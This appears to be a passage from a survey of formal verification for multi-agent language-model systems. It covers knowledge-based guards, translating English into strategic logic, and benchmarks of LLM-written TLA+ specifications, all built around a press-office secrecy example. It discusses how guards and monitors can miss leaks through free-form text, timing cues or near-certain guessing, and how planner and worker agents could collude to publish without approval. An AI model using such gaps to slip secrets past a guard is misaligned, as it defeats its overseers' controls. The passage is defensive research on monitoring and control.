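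A monitor also observes only the current run. It can check the payment rule, but checking ignorance or the existence of a strategy requires a model, because both depend on what could have happened in other runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which checks messages between negotiating agents at run time, reports no known work that connects model checking against temporal and strategic formulas with language-model agents that must follow a negotiation protocol.

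### A guard with knowledge conditions

Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, propose a design that uses the knowledge operator K to control a language model's actions. The model only suggests an action. A separate program, the guard, compares the suggestion with an exact record of who knows what and permits or denies it.

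Their formal results concern gossip protocols. Each agent starts with one secret, and in a call two agents exchange all the secrets they have. In the paper's example, the language model proposes a call between a and b on the condition that a does not yet know b's secret. The guard permits the call. If the model proposes the same call again under the same condition, the guard denies it, because a now knows b's secret. Agents remember their calls and what they learned from each, so this is knowledge with perfect recall.

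Nasiri and colleagues define knowledge as probability one and prove that changing the probabilities of possible histories never changes a verdict about K, as long as they all stay above zero. This helps in the guard example but is a problem for secrecy in the press office example. Language models usually choose their words at random, and unless the software cuts off unlikely words, each has some chance of appearing. The real planner's habit of booking a room when a bid is planned may therefore be strong but not certain. The worker would then not "know" the secret but could almost always guess it, as with the biased coin at the cryptographers' dinner. For secrecy in language-model systems, an engineer would need a limit on probabilities as well as a K formula.

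The paper describes an architecture and gives proof sketches, but no implementation. Its formal model covers only calls and does not define how free-form messages affect knowledge. A guard built this way would keep a correct record only if agents could not pass on secrets in the ordinary text that language models produce.

### Writing the formulas and finding the strategies

Work in this field has so far used strategic logic mainly as a target for translation from natural language. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to turn English requirements into ATL and ATL* formulas. Experts wrote 1,100 examples by hand, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The best trained model reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the strongest commercial model, which was given only a few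 examples. The scoring was done by another language model, chosen because it agreed best with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many correct paraphrases.

The ambiguities matter for the press office. "The planner and the worker cannot publish without approval" may mean that neither can do so alone, or that they can't do so together. Only the second reading rules out collusion, but a checker would accept either formula without a warning. Aruta and colleagues include both readings in their data when both are admissible. They also built the translator into the VITAMIN model checker, but the user still has to supply the model.

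Language models can also help search for strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, a language model proposes simple strategies and a model checker tests each one, rejecting any that fail. The experiments covered models with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents. The method can confirm that a strategy exists but can't show that none does, because the language model may miss one. It therefore can't establish the press office's third requirement.

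### Formal models written by language models

Someone has to write the permissive model, but software changes too often for a team to spend months on each version. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) presents genRTEC, a method that turns plain descriptions of multi-agent systems into executable specifications. The paper reports high accuracy, though tests that start from real code are more demanding.

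*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on writing formal models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a specification language that engineers use for distributed software. The benchmark checks each model's syntax, whether it runs, whether it satisfies given requirements, and whether it can reproduce steps recorded from the real system. The recorded steps are the most important test here, because a permissive model is useful only if it allows everything the real software does. Any recorded step that the model doesn't allow proves that it has left something out.

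Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, reports that leading models scored close to 100% for syntax on this benchmark but averaged only about 46% on recorded steps. In his own experiment, four Claude models each wrote a JavaScript specification of a spinlock, a simple lock that lets one thread at a time use a resource. He recorded 28 steps from a real operating system:

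| Language model | States the specification reaches | Recorded steps reproduced | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | 25 | 3 of 3 |
| Fable 5 | 7 | 14 | 3 of 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 14 | 3 of 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 of 3 |

Haiku's specification never leaves its initial state, so it satisfies every requirement. The six steps it reproduces are those in which the lock did not change. In a model with one state, every agent also knows everything that is true. A press office model with the same fault would pass the payment check, but the result would prove nothing about the press office.

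The middle scores make the specifications look worse than they are. Fable's specification failed every lock release in the replay because the replay set only the observable variables, and the specification also relied on a hidden one. Releases worked when the specification ran from its own initial state. When Dubray asked for a simpler format, all 40 specifications of the spinlock and a distributed lock service passed every test. None of 20 first attempts passed for an implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. A handwritten specification reproduced all 97 recorded steps, so the task was possible. Press office software probably falls between a spinlock and Raft in difficulty, and a team would do well to replay logs before trusting any machine-written model of that software.

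Open-weight models did worse in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), which tested 25 of them on 26 specifications using four prompting methods. At best, 26.6% of the results had valid syntax, and 8.6% passed the model checker. Three of the prompting methods produced no passes because of file and module errors, so those zeros are weak evidence of how well the models understood the systems. Even when a specification passes, the checker's verdict is exact only for the configuration it explored, such as a particular number of threads, as *TLA+-Bench* (2026) points out.

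These benchmarks use languages with no built-in way to record what each agent can see. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models can write good ISPL programs. In ISPL, a wrong choice of local state can reverse a verdict about what agents know without changing any recorded step.

### Whether a language model "knows" in this sense

There is a good case for using K here. A worker's context is a finite text that the software can store, so an engineer can say exactly what information the worker has received. Assuming logical omniscience also does little harm when checking secrecy, because nobody can list in advance which inferences a given language model will draw from scattered hints.

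A language model also has information outside its context. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older expert systems, which stored explicit facts and rules, with language models, whose knowledge is implicit in their weights. Suppose the confidential file was in the worker's training data. The permissive model lets the bid vary freely and puts only the context in the worker's local state, so under the formula the worker does not know the secret, even though the real worker might recite it.

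Claims of positive knowledge have the opposite weakness, since the worker may overlook an approval that is in its context. It can also act on an approval that never existed, just as the agents in the customer-service study acted on identifiers they had invented. K can't describe that state, because an agent can only know what is true. A logic of belief would fit better, but it would need evidence of what the model believes other than the text it has read.

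Tiny differences between local states can also make an agent seem to know too much, as with the aircraft's percepts. If the planner takes a second longer to answer when a bid is planned, the time stamps in the worker's context differ, so the worker "knows" the secret even if no language model would notice the difference.

These objections matter more for some of the press office's requirements than for others. For secrecy, K over the full context is a sensible standard, provided that the secret was never in the training data and the engineer limits what the worker can guess. For payments, the gateway should look up the approval itself rather than rely on what the worker knows.
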